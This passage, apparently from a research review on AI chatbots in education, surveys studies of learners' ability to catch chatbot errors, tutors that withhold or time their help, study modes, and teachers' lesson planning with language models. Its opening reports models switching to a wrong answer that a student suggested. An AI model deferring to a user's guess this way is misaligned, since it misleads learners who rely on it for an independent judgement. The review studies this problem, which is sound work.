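The model favoured the correct answer when the student offered no view, but gave two different wrong answers with near certainty when the student did offer a view. It gave answer A no probability even when the student mentioned it. Across all the questions, suggestions had little effect on answers that were already very likely or very unlikely, which may explain why more capable models generally changed their answers less. But capability was not the only factor. GPT-4.1 is newer and generally more capable than GPT-4o, yet it switched to an answer the student had mentioned on 6.2% of questions, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o.

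Some of this shift could be reasonable, because a student's guess is evidence about the answer if the student is usually right. But a student who asks a tutor to check an answer wants a judgement that doesn't depend on the guess.

Arvin's study involved no real students, and the models had to reply with one letter, without room to work through the question. Results in real conversations could be better or worse. In *The Yes-Bot Problem*, Mishra argues that they are worse, because a student builds on the first mistake the model confirms and the model elaborates in turn. That is plausible, but Mishra offers no measurements.

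Advising students to ask questions without revealing their guesses conflicts with how many tutors work. GPT Tutor in the Turkish trial, for example, began by asking for the student's own attempt, which is good teaching but also gives the model a guess to agree with. The teachers' notes in its prompt presumably reduced this risk somewhat, but a general chatbot has no such notes.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites research finding that feedback which calls a wrong answer correct harms students and is harder for them to detect than other errors. It is hard to notice because it tells them they were right.

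### Why novices rarely notice

Suppose a beginner in statistics reads that a drug trial was "significant at the 5% level" and asks a chatbot what that means. The chatbot replies that there is only a 5% chance that the drug does nothing. This is a common misreading of the 5%, which is the chance that a drug that does nothing would still get a significant result. The chance that a drug with a significant result does nothing can be much higher. If a company tests 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work, and its trials detect 80 of those, about 45 of the 900 useless drugs will also pass by chance. So about 45 of the 125 drugs that pass, or 36%, do nothing.

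The beginner has little chance of catching this, because the reply is short and clear and fits with everything they know so far. They also cannot test it the way a student can test a solution to an equation by substituting it back in. The next week, without using the chatbot, they apply the same misunderstanding to another trial and reach another wrong conclusion.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues tested how well learners cope with errors of this kind. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics, programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics being studied, and put it in an environment like an online course. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could consult the chatbot as they liked.

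The conditions favoured catching the errors, since participants had an online textbook, a search engine, a button under every reply for reporting problems, and a small cash bonus for using it. Yet Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university, reports that the average chance of successfully reporting an error was about 15%. Participants who met errors got between 25% and 30% of the practice problems right, compared with between 60% and 66% of the same problems for those whose chatbot made no errors.

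Some participants may have noticed a mistake and looked up the right answer without reporting it, so 15% is best read as a minimum. But if most participants had noticed and discarded the errors, their scores would probably not have halved. The study was a quasi-experiment rather than a randomised trial. Participants also had the faulty chatbot open while they practised, so their scores cannot show how much of the damage lasted. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning outcomes and lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

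People with less experience of chatbots and people who were not native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered scores on the practice problems most among women and among people who knew less about statistics beforehand. The release does not explain the difference between women and men.

Interviews and surveys partly explain why so few people checked. Some participants checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew, and beginners know too little for this to happen often. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, partly because it sounded fluent and confident. Participants who trusted it less correctly reported its errors more often. Li suggests introducing such chatbots only after students have first encountered a concept, for example when they are preparing for a test.

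More knowledge does not always help. In the physics study, students who received wrong feedback rated its correctness at 4.0 out of 5 on average, and students who received correct feedback rated theirs at 4.3. The difference was not statistically significant, though with only nine wrong cases the study could have missed a moderate difference. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments. *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education* (2025) similarly reports that nine ninth-graders rated a spoken programming tutor's competence and dependability at 5.65 out of 7, even though its feedback had what the researchers call a high error rate.

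Students did much better in a study by Deutsch and Oca, who showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions written by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students rejected the wrong solutions 92% of the time. All of them had taken or were taking a relevant course, so they were not novices in the way Li's participants were.

Perhaps more importantly, the students' only task in the survey was to judge the solutions. Someone told to look for errors reads differently from someone trying to finish a problem set, and these students may have been too suspicious, because they also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. Students who used AI more often were worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. This is weak evidence that frequent use weakens judgement, because the correlation comes from 38 volunteers at one university, and students with weaker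 judgement may use AI more.

### Feedback that was wrong every time

One randomised trial found that learners could gain even from feedback that was always wrong. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) assigned 252 learners to four groups and had them work on twelve mathematics problems on an online tutoring platform. One group got no feedback. The other three got feedback written by a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the cases. Learners answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and the researchers measured learning gain as the improvement.

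Learners who got fully accurate feedback improved significantly more than those who got none, and so did learners whose feedback was wrong every time. The group that got only wrong feedback also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion. The researchers did not find a significant gain in the group whose feedback was wrong half the time.

Steinbach and colleagues think that learners in the all-wrong group noticed the errors and so worked harder. The ratings support this, since learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. The study's extended abstract contradicts itself on how useful learners found the wrong feedback, so that measure cannot help explain the result.

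The weak result for the half-wrong group may be chance, since each group had only about 63 people. It may also be that mixed feedback is harder to handle than consistently bad feedback. Learners who find that every piece of feedback is wrong can learn to ignore it or argue with it, but when half of it is right, they have to judge each piece separately. A real tutor that is wrong a few per cent of the time may be even harder to handle, because long runs of good answers give a student little reason for suspicion. No group in the trial received feedback like that.

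Li and colleagues found that errors did serious damage, and Steinbach and colleagues found that they did not. The studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

- **What the errors were compared with.** Li's participants did worse than people with an accurate chatbot. Steinbach's did better than people with no feedback at all. Wrong help could be worse than right help and still better than none.
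- **How easy the errors were to spot.** Li's team designed a specific factual error to suit each topic. Steinbach's learners evidently found theirs easier to recognise, at least when every piece of feedback contained one.
- **When the learner saw the error.** Steinbach's learners received feedback on problems, so they presumably had thoughts of their own to compare it with. Li's participants could consult the chatbot before making any attempt.
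- **What the researchers measured.** Li's practice scores directly include any wrong answer that a participant took from the chatbot. Steinbach's gain comes from questions that learners answered before and after the lesson.

An experiment by Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, gives some support to the first of these explanations. People who saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers learned less than people who saw correct explanations, but more than people who saw only the correct answer. In another of their experiments, which used a model's explanations, people who tried the problems before reading the explanations benefited most. Both experiments used earlier models, but people probably respond to a flawed explanation in much the same way whichever model wrote it.

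Teachers have long used mistakes deliberately. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite research in which students who examined and corrected wrong solutions understood the material more deeply than students who studied only correct ones. Those students knew that the solutions were wrong. The main difficulty with a chatbot's errors is that they aren't marked as errors, so students usually don't know when an answer is wrong.

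### Warnings, hedges and shorter replies

Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues tested a similar warning with 252 seventh-graders at a secondary school in Tokyo, who were practising systems of equations with hints from a cartoon fox called Maddox. A randomly chosen group saw a pop-up message saying that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others saw a message asking them to read his messages carefully. The hints were prewritten and correct for both groups.

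The warned students asked for about 45% more hints per step, but they made about as many errors as the others and took about as long. It is strange that they asked for more hints after being told that Maddox, the fox giving them, might be unreliable, although they may have wanted another hint to compare with the last one. The warning changed their behaviour, but since Maddox made no mistakes, the experiment cannot show whether it would have helped anyone catch one. Cancelled classes also kept many students from taking the final test, so there are no results on learning.

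Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, revisited errors in teaching by changing how a chatbot writes. One version gave shorter replies, and the other always expressed uncertainty. The researchers reasoned that long, confident replies overload learners and encourage too much trust.

Shorter replies helped learners detect faulty logic, presumably because a gap in an argument is easier to see with less text around it, but did not lead them to use other resources more. A short reply can therefore help when the error is visible in the reply itself, but a false fact stated briefly, such as the one-sentence misreading of the 5% level, still looks like any other fact.

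The chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed. Part of the problem is that a hedge on every reply doesn't help learners tell which replies are wrong. Suppose that 5 of a chatbot's 100 replies contain an error and a student has time to check 10. If all 100 carry the same hedge, the student has to pick at random and will find an average of 0.5 errors. If the chatbot hedged only 10 replies, including 4 of the 5 with errors, the student could check those 10 and find 4 errors.

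Hedges like that would require a chatbot whose expressed doubt tracks its actual chance of being wrong. Li and colleagues conclude that the signal of uncertainty needs to be more credible, and that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need something to keep them engaged, since avoiding a wrong answer does not by itself teach them the right one.

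## Tutors that withhold answers or time their help

Warnings and hedges leave students to protect themselves, while guardrails are meant to make even a tired or hurried student do some of the work.

Suppose a jacket costs $68 after a 15% discount and a student has to find the original price. A common mistake is to add 15% of $68, which gives $78.20. If the student pastes the question into a plain chatbot, it correctly answers $80 and explains that $68 is 85% of the original price, so 68 ÷ 0.85 = 80. The student can copy the $80 without reading the explanation.

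A hint-giving tutor starts by asking what the student has tried. The student types 78.20, and the tutor suggests checking it by taking 15% off $78.20. That leaves $66.47, not $68, so the answer is wrong. The tutor then asks what the 15% was a percentage of. A student who sees that it was the original price can work out the rest. But the student may instead type "idk", get a smaller question, and type "idk" again.

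Withholding the answer guards against copying, but not against the model's errors. If the model arrives at a wrong answer, such as $78.20, its hints will steer the student toward it. Developers can reduce this risk by putting a verified solution in the prompt, as the Turkish trial did with its hint-giving tutor, or by supplying course texts. With course texts, the software usually searches for passages related to the student's question and adds them to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Neither method prevents all errors. GPT-4's feedback to statistics students in Munich contained errors in about 7% of cases, even though the model had the correct answer to every exercise.

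Some tutors give no help until the student has submitted an attempt. This makes students decide how to start, which is often the hardest part of an exercise, and gives them an attempt to compare with the reply. Others delay or ration access, for example by opening the chatbot only after several failed tries, to break the habit of asking at the first difficulty. The idea draws on research into *productive failure*, which suggests that people often learn more from an explanation after struggling with the problem themselves.

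A *mastery rule* keeps students on a topic until they have answered, say, three questions in a row correctly. A student who got past the jacket question without understanding it then has to answer one about a bicycle. The rule gives students a reason to understand the help they get, but only if the tutor also withholds answers, because otherwise they can copy three correct answers in a row.

### Hints or full explanations

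In one direct test, giving students answers worked better than giving them hints first. For *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 American college students through the paid-study website Prolific. The students worked through 13 tasks on the multimedia principle, which holds that people learn better from words and pictures together than from words alone. After each submission, GPT-5 wrote feedback based on a teacher's slides. Students were randomly assigned to get either the correct answer and an explanation straight away, or encouragement and a hint first, with the answer shown only if they continued to struggle.

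On a 20-point test immediately afterwards, the students who got immediate answers averaged 11.24 and those who got hints first averaged 10.40, after adjusting for earlier scores, a gap of roughly 0.3 SD. The hint group rated its feedback as more encouraging and said it gave them more independence. They also reported more mental effort, although they spent about the same time on the tasks (31 minutes against 29).

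It is unclear why the hints did worse. Students in the hint group were more likely to submit three or more answers to the same task, and students who did this tended to score lower on the test. Cao and colleagues suspect that some students rushed through the hints to reach the answer, as students also do with older tutoring software. In their analysis, though, a benefit from encouragement roughly offset the harm associated with repeated submissions, which leaves nearly the whole gap unexplained.

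Walker and colleagues liken the immediate-answer version to an ordinary chatbot, but its students had to submit their own answer before they saw the right one, whereas students with the plain chatbot in the Turkish trial could ask before trying anything. Both of Cao's groups also had feedback based on the same slides. The study therefore tests whether hints help students who have already made an attempt and have access to sound material. The hints did not help these students learn one principle, as measured by a test taken minutes later.

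Explanations seem to help. Walker and colleagues describe a trial by Blasco and Charisi (2025) with 122 high school students in Belgium and Spain, in which a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step improved performance more than one that gave only the solution. A chatbot that taught by asking questions increased engagement, but students found it less helpful than a direct one.

Adding advice on how to study did not help either. In a trial by Fütterer and colleagues (2026), also covered in Walker's review, 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 studied physics or English with a chatbot. One version prompted them to think about why the material was useful, another prompted them to use learning strategies, and a third was standard ChatGPT. Neither set of prompts significantly improved students' knowledge, interest, effort or use of strategies, and the strategy prompts made the material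 seem less relevant. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether any version beat ordinary study.

*Towards SocratiCode* (2026) describes a four-week study in which participants helped design a programming tutor for school students. They consistently preferred hints and several attempts to immediate solutions, though people who volunteer to design a tutor are probably keener than most learners. The participants also got confused when the tutor introduced new code without explaining it, which suggests that hints help only learners who know enough to act on them.

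*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a British trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. One tutor said students quite often got frustrated and lost interest in the question, so the tutor had to override the model.

### Delaying or rationing access

Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026), in *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, tested whether software can choose a better moment to offer help than the student can. In Barcelona, 105 university students read three short texts about social media and self-image and answered questions on each. Some always had a chatbot, some never had one, and for the rest a program decided whether and when to open it. The researchers had trained this program on simulated students, rewarding it for opening the chatbot after failed attempts and penalizing it for opening the chatbot too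 early.

After a group drawing activity, which kept students from relying on short-term memory, everyone answered questions on the texts without help. The table gives the averages.

| Chatbot access | Requests to the chatbot | Unassisted score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 11.25 | 4.03 |
| Timed by the program | 2.46 | 5.11 |
| Never | 0 | 5.25 |

Students with timed access to the chatbot outperformed students with free access by 0.59 SD, but did no better than students with no chatbot. About 43% of the timed group never used the chatbot, either because the program kept it closed or because they chose not to. The simplest explanation is that the program helped mainly by keeping students away from the chatbot for most of the session. The timed group also made fewer mistakes during practice than the group without a chatbot, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers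 adjusted for gender, because the gender balance differed across the groups.

The free-access result may also overstate the harm. The researchers strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot whenever they had it, and mentioned copying and pasting questions into it. They also gave everyone in a session the same kind of access, so with only nine sessions, a few unusual groups of students could have shifted the averages.

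In the German trial that Fischer reports, students who had to wait a fixed time for the chatbot did worse than those with free access. According to Walker and colleagues, the 334 university students had 25 minutes to study economics, and the restricted group could use the chatbot only after ten minutes, or 40% of the session.

Other trials in the same review found that timing had little effect. Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 97 American graduate students to write hints for fixing faulty code. Those who could use AI only after submitting their own hint wrote better hints, but did no better on a later test. Rai and colleagues (2026) gave 90 beginners in programming a tutor that either offered help unprompted or waited for a request, and found no significant difference in learning.

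Answering first may still make students more sceptical of AI. Islam and colleagues (2026) found that American undergraduates who had to answer independently before consulting AI rated it as less credible than students with unrestricted access did. This scepticism might help them catch more wrong answers, but the study had only 42 students, and students who trust a tool less don't necessarily check its answers.

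### Mastery rules and the order of practice

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which randomised 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. For one class period in March 2026, the students practised mathematics on a platform that the researchers' team had built. Half had an AI tutor. Independently of that, half had a mastery rule, which required them to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

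The tutor avoided giving direct answers. A button labelled "Help me get started" offered a choice between two first steps, one based on a common misconception. After a mistake, the tutor led the student through the problem in stages, while students without the tutor saw a complete worked solution. About a week later, all students took a four-question test without help. Two questions covered the topic they had practised, and two covered a topic that other students had practised.

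Without the tutor, the mastery rule led students to complete 4.6 more questions in the first exercise and raised the share who got three in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it made no detectable difference a week later. Three correct answers in a row can be a weak sign of understanding. A student who has probability p of getting each question right needs an average of (1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p)) questions to get three in a row. At p = 0.6 that is about nine questions, so a student who gets 40% of questions wrong and learns nothing will usually still pass if the lesson is long enough.

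The AI tutor slowed students down but helped them recover from mistakes. Among students under the mastery rule, those with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer but took almost three minutes longer to get there, which left less time for later exercises in a single class period.

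The gains a week later were small. Under the mastery rule, 40.2% of students with the tutor correctly answered the test question on the first practised exercise, compared with 37.0% of students without it. This is weak evidence, because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6.5% of the time if the tutor had no effect, and the researchers measured several outcomes. Without the mastery rule, the tutor had almost no effect on the test. But practice alone raised the score on the first exercise by only about four percentage points, so a gain of three from adding the tutor would be worthwhile. The website was slow on some days, which probably held back the tutor more than the plain software, and the tutor's results looked better when the site ran faster.

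A designer can change which problem students see next instead of limiting what the tutor tells them. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Chung and colleagues, reports a trial of this approach in a five-month Python course for 770 Taiwanese high school students. All the students used the same tutor, built on GPT-4o. For one group, software adapted the order of the practice problems to each student's behaviour, while the other group worked through a fixed order from easy to hard.

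The adaptive group scored about 0.15 SD higher on a certification exam taken without AI. Walker and colleagues report that beginners and students at lower-tier schools gained most, and that greater engagement may explain the gains better than the number or difficulty of problems. This evidence is stronger than most in this area because the course lasted months and the exam was unassisted. But both groups had the tutor, so the result shows only the value of choosing problems well.

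### Learning modes in ordinary chatbots

AI companies have added similar guardrails to their general chatbots. OpenAI released Study Mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, and Google released Guided Learning for Gemini a week or so later. Both steer the chatbot towards asking questions and explaining in steps instead of giving a finished answer. Neither comes with a teacher's verified solution to the student's homework. Students can also choose not to use either mode, and at launch they could switch Study Mode off in the middle of a conversation.

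The evidence for these modes is thin. Walker and colleagues describe one trial of Study Mode, by Kao and colleagues (2025), with 90 tenth-graders in Taiwan doing inquiry activities. Students who got questions and feedback from Study Mode scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than students who got feedback from classmates or no extra support. They also reported more confidence and engagement, but the groups did not differ significantly in their ability to regulate their own learning.

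Guided Learning raised mathematics scores by 0.26 SD in a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers set the objectives and built the tool into their lessons. Neither trial compared the learning mode with the same company's ordinary chatbot, so neither shows that the guardrails produced the gains. Fütterer's trial probably comes closest to that comparison because it added teaching prompts to a general chatbot. It found no gain.

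### When students can go elsewhere

Most of these experiments gave students only one tool. At home, a student who wants the answer can close the tutor and ask another chatbot, and a student in Study Mode may not have to leave the app. Common Sense Media's survey found that far more teenagers use general chatbots for schoolwork than use tutors. The fall in time spent on word problems on the mathematics platform ALEKS is also consistent with students leaving a practice program to get answers elsewhere.

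Suppose a plain chatbot lowers later test scores by 0.2 SD, as in Turkey, and a hint-giving tutor does no harm. If six in ten students given the tutor do their homework with a plain chatbot anyway, the class's average score falls by 0.12 SD, so the tutor prevents only 40% of the harm.

Students can also ignore a tutor without leaving the site. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. Struggling students in randomly chosen grades practised on Khan Academy, a free learning site, during their regular remedial mathematics sessions. The site's AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and did not give answers. In the second year, 96% of the students messaged it at least once. Yet the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

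Most of the messages showed little thought. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and 13% were low-effort messages such as "idk" or requests for the answer. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. A bare answer is a reasonable reply to a tutor that keeps asking questions, so some of these students may have been thinking more than their messages show. In one exchange that the researchers paraphrase, a student demanded the answer, saying that the question was already marked wrong and there was no point in trying again.

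Students in the programme gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year compared with the usual remedial lessons, about what would be expected from earlier research for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI. The records suggest that many students never took up the tutor, although a news summary listed by EdWorkingPapers describes students as largely giving up on it when it withheld answers. Among students still attending the sessions, use held steady at about 2.6 conversations a week during the second year. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, and the share of exercise sessions with a message did not detectably change.

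Low use is common elsewhere too. LA School Report describes a study of another AI tutoring programme whose students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. They averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) recommends limiting copying and pasting, among other measures. That may help inside an AI tutor, but a student can still photograph the screen and send it to another chatbot. Guardrails probably work best in a supervised lesson, where the teacher can see what students have open, or on practice that counts little towards the grade, where copying gains them little.

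### Why the results conflict

Walker and colleagues suggest that the content a tutor adds may matter as well as the type of tool. In Turkey, teachers wrote notes on each exercise for the hint-giving tutor, which avoided the harm the plain chatbot did. By contrast, GPT-5 wrote the hints in Cao's study, and Fütterer's prompts added nothing about physics or English. On this view, withholding answers matters less than giving the model sound material from someone who knows the subject and the students.

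The largest trial supporting this idea, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered about 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, including tutors, coaching chatbots and simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools immediately or a term later, then compared scores on supervised exams with those from earlier years. The tools raised scores by 0.26 to 0.32 SD, depending on whether the analysis compared classes or individual students.

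Given the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6 SD, and the trial cannot show which design features helped. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer, so the trial is as much evidence for that requirement as for teacher-supplied content. Instructors also had trouble controlling the models. One rewrote the prompt repeatedly, but the chatbot still gave too much away and answered questions meant for class discussion. Students in the comparison classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the gain may come partly from replacing chatbots that were worse for learning.

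Accurate content has not been enough by itself, either. The Turkish tutor had the teachers' notes, but its students did no better on the exam than students with only their books. Walker and colleagues also describe a trial by Taneja and colleagues (2026) in which 124 people studied cell division. Those who used a text-only chatbot that drew on a textbook scored lowest. Those who used a version with images scored higher, but no higher than those who searched the textbook. Differences in content also cannot explain Cao's result, since both groups had feedback based on the same slides. Most of the harm in Turkey seems to have come from copying, which accurate content does not prevent.

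Another explanation is that we can learn little about schoolchildren from short studies of paid adults. Cao's participants were 32 on average, earned $15, and had no grade at stake. They may have read an explanation that a 14-year-old with three other assignments due would skip. The test also came minutes after the practice, so it may have missed benefits of hints that take longer to appear. These are good reasons not to give schoolchildren immediate answers based on this study.

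But trials in schools have not produced strong evidence for hints either. Fütterer's study and the Chattanooga trial both involved schoolchildren. In Chattanooga, students who saw full solutions after their mistakes learned nearly as much as students whose AI tutor withheld answers. Free access did harm in a short experiment with adult university students in Barcelona.

Whether students had to try before seeing an answer could explain more of the results. In Cao's study and in Chattanooga, everyone tried first, and full solutions then did better than hints or about as well. In Turkey and Barcelona, students with free access could ask the chatbot straight away, and they learned less than students without one. The studies by Singh and Fischer are evidence against this explanation, because making students work alone first brought no learning gain in one and a loss in the other. Both were short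 and involved university students, so they do not settle what would happen in schools.

A better study would randomly assign schoolchildren either to try first or to ask the AI freely, and separately to get either hints or full explanations, then test them without AI several weeks later.

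## What lesson planning with a language model saves and what it gets wrong

Teachers who plan lessons with a language model usually have time to check its output, but they don't always use it.

Suppose a science teacher wants a quiz on density for a class of 12-year-olds. The teacher asks a language model for a draft, checks and adapts it, and gives the quiz to the class. One question in the draft is "Which of these blocks will sink in water?"

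| Block | Mass | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 g | 60 cm³ |
| B | 30 g | 25 cm³ |
| C | 80 g | 100 cm³ |
| D | 12 g | 10 cm³ |

The answer key lists B as the block that sinks. A block sinks in water if its density is above 1 g per cm³, and B's density is 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2, so the key looks right. But D's density is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 too, so the question has two correct answers. A teacher who checks only B will miss this, while working out all four densities reveals it and also shows that C, the heaviest block, floats. Students who think heavy things sink will pick C, so the teacher can prepare a reply.

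Teachers can stop using their own judgement at every stage of planning a lesson with a language model. A teacher who asks for "a quiz on density" leaves the model to decide what the class needs to practise. Once the quiz is written, accepting it is easier than asking whether a quiz was the right activity. The teacher may then skim the quiz instead of working through it, and discover a mistake only when a student complains in class. Miller, in *History with HAL 9000*, asks whether teachers who have ChatGPT generate a quiz are prepared enough to respond to students' answers, though he adds that the same worry applies to any material someone else prepared.

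### What teachers ask for

In *Analyzing Human-AI Interactions*, Leiva, Ribeiro and colleagues studied more than 150,000 messages that about 4,400 teachers sent to chatbots on the education platform SchoolAI in October 2024. The researchers used a language model to classify the messages. In just over half, teachers asked the chatbot to produce something, such as a lesson plan, a test or feedback on student work. In another 31% they asked for information or advice, and in 15% they only shared a thought or feeling.

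About two in five messages concerned curriculum and content, and the most common kind of message was a request for information about them. One teacher asked what a cotton broker was and how one made money. Another asked whether Article I of the US Constitution sets out the powers of Congress, which it does. Teachers who need to ask such questions may be no better than students at judging the replies.

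Most exchanges were short, with fewer than ten messages from the teacher. A short exchange could mean that the first draft was good, that the teacher gave up, or that the teacher rewrote the draft elsewhere. The chat records end before teachers would start checking the drafts, so they cannot show how much checking teachers did.

Asking for advice seems to work differently from asking for materials. In *Making ChatGPT Work For Me*, Keppler, Sinchaisri and Snyder (2024) watched 24 American teachers use GPT-4 for 15 minutes each in autumn 2023. Of the teachers' 201 requests, 55% asked the model to make something, 15% to find something, 10.5% to give them a starting point, and 15.5% to help them think something through. In 66 of 80 conversations, the teacher made only one kind of request.

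Keppler and Snyder then reported on the 24 teachers' experience over the whole school year. Only those who used the model for both materials and advice felt they were getting more done, and they also said their teaching was more effective. Many teachers spent as long getting an acceptable draft and revising it as they would have spent writing the material themselves.

This evidence is weak because it relies on a small group of new users' reports of their own productivity. The teachers who asked for advice may also have been more skilled or more enthusiastic to begin with, and current models probably need less correcting. Still, teachers have to think about a suggestion before they can use it in a lesson, but they can print a finished worksheet without checking it.

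### Time saved in English science departments

The best evidence on time savings comes from a trial reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024), which involved 259 teachers of Year 7 and 8 science (ages 11 to 13) at 68 English secondary schools. For ten weeks in summer 2024, teachers at a randomly chosen half of the schools prepared lessons with ChatGPT and were given an online guide to using it, while teachers at the other half avoided generative AI. All the teachers recorded their preparation time in a weekly diary.

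In the last five weeks, teachers in the ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, 31% less than the 81.5 minutes in the other group. The saving was already 27% in the first five weeks, according to a Stanford review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*. Meanwhile, the share of lessons that teachers prepared with ChatGPT fell from 39% to 29%, perhaps because they learned where it was useful.

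The saving is surprisingly large for such light use. Poet and Aston, two of the evaluators, explain in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that the average teacher taught these year groups for about five hours a week, so the comparison group spent about 16 minutes preparing each hour of teaching. If the ChatGPT group used the tool for 29% of its five hours, and the whole saving came from those lessons, it saved about 17 minutes per hour, more than the comparison group spent preparing an average hour.

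Teachers may have reserved ChatGPT for the lessons that needed the most work. They also knew which group they were in and timed themselves, so some may have reported saving time because they expected to. Random assignment does not remove this bias.

The teachers mostly used ChatGPT to write questions and quizzes, find ideas for activities and adapt existing materials. Many departments already had shared slides for every lesson, so the trial tested ChatGPT's help with parts of a lesson more than its help with planning from scratch. Teachers rarely asked ChatGPT to revise what it had written. Those who adapted texts successfully usually specified a reading age, because ChatGPT's normal style was too dense for many 11- to 13-year-olds.

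Teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time. Poet and Aston point out that checking for accuracy may be more work for these teachers. They may have saved more time because they had more to gain from a ready explanation or because they checked less, and the diaries don't show which.

Saving time on one task does not always shorten a teacher's week. Most teachers in the trial spent the time they saved on other planning or teaching work, though some reduced their workload. Fesler and colleagues also describe a Brazilian study in which software that gave students feedback on their essays did not reduce the hours teachers worked at home.

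A more recent survey, reported in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), also found modest savings. Most teachers who use AI for work said it saves them time, but 63% put the saving at two hours a week or less. One teacher told the station that writing multiple-choice questions used to take more than an hour and now takes five minutes. Five minutes leaves little time to work through each question as a student would.

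### How the English trial judged quality

Roy and colleagues found no evidence that lesson materials from the two groups differed in quality. Five science teachers ranked 30 samples, 15 from each group, without knowing how they were made. The teachers considered how clear and engaging the materials were, whether they suited the age group, and whether the science was accurate.

This is much weaker evidence than the result on time. With 15 samples in each group, the comparison could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1 SD or more, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss or gain in quality. The evaluators had hoped for more samples, and the teachers probably sent their best work, since they chose which samples to send.

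The panel also saw the materials after the teachers had checked and changed them, so the result applies to ChatGPT combined with a specialist science teacher, usually an experienced one. It is only weak evidence of the quality of ChatGPT's drafts. In three cases where panel members questioned the accuracy of the science, the evaluators checked the original exchanges and found no errors in what ChatGPT had written. This is mildly reassuring, especially as the trial used the free version, GPT-3.5, which was already outdated.

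Of the 69 teachers who answered the final survey, 52% said the quality of their materials was similar to before, 26% said it was higher and 22% said it was slightly lower.

The trial did not measure what pupils learned. The evaluators considered doing so, but a standardised test would have covered few of the topics taught in ten weeks, and any effect would probably have been too small to detect. They treated time and the quality of materials as possible steps towards better learning.

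Later research has not filled the gap. Fesler and colleagues searched 818 papers available by October 2025 and found eight with strong causal evidence about educators. Most of the eight concern feedback and advice to teachers and tutors, and the review's evidence on lesson preparation comes mainly from the English trial. In the same review, Poet calls for research on how less experienced teachers can benefit without spending extra time checking.

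### Lesson plans from a one-line request

A teacher who checks little will teach something close to the model's first draft. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for lesson plans on each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts civics curriculum for 8th grade (about age 13), and examined the drafts.

The researchers first asked ten local history teachers what they would type. Most gave a broad request, so the researchers used two short ones. The first was "Write a lesson plan for" followed by the topic, and the second asked for a "highly interactive" lesson. The two requests produced 310 plans containing 2,230 activities.

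They then sorted the activities using Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks tasks by the kind of thinking they require, from remembering facts up to evaluating arguments and creating something new. In a lesson on Shays' Rebellion, an uprising of indebted Massachusetts farmers in 1786, listing the causes would rank near the bottom and arguing whether the farmers were justified would rank near the top. The plans rarely included tasks near the top.

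The plans also rarely included diverse perspectives. The researchers judged this on a four-level scale, from mentioning a few notable people to having students act on a social problem. A lesson on westward expansion would rate fairly high if it included accounts by Indigenous people who lost their land and by Chinese railway workers who faced discrimination.

The study did not compare the chatbots' plans with teachers' own, so it cannot show that using a chatbot makes lessons worse. Teachers were already taking plans from websites, and Trust and colleagues cite research rating much of the material on the most popular one, Teachers Pay Teachers, as low to moderate in quality. They also cite a 1999 study finding that first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of Bloom's taxonomy. A teacher can ask a chatbot for a debate or particular sources, and models have improved a great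 deal since 2024. The study does show that teachers cannot rely on a short request to get a demanding lesson.

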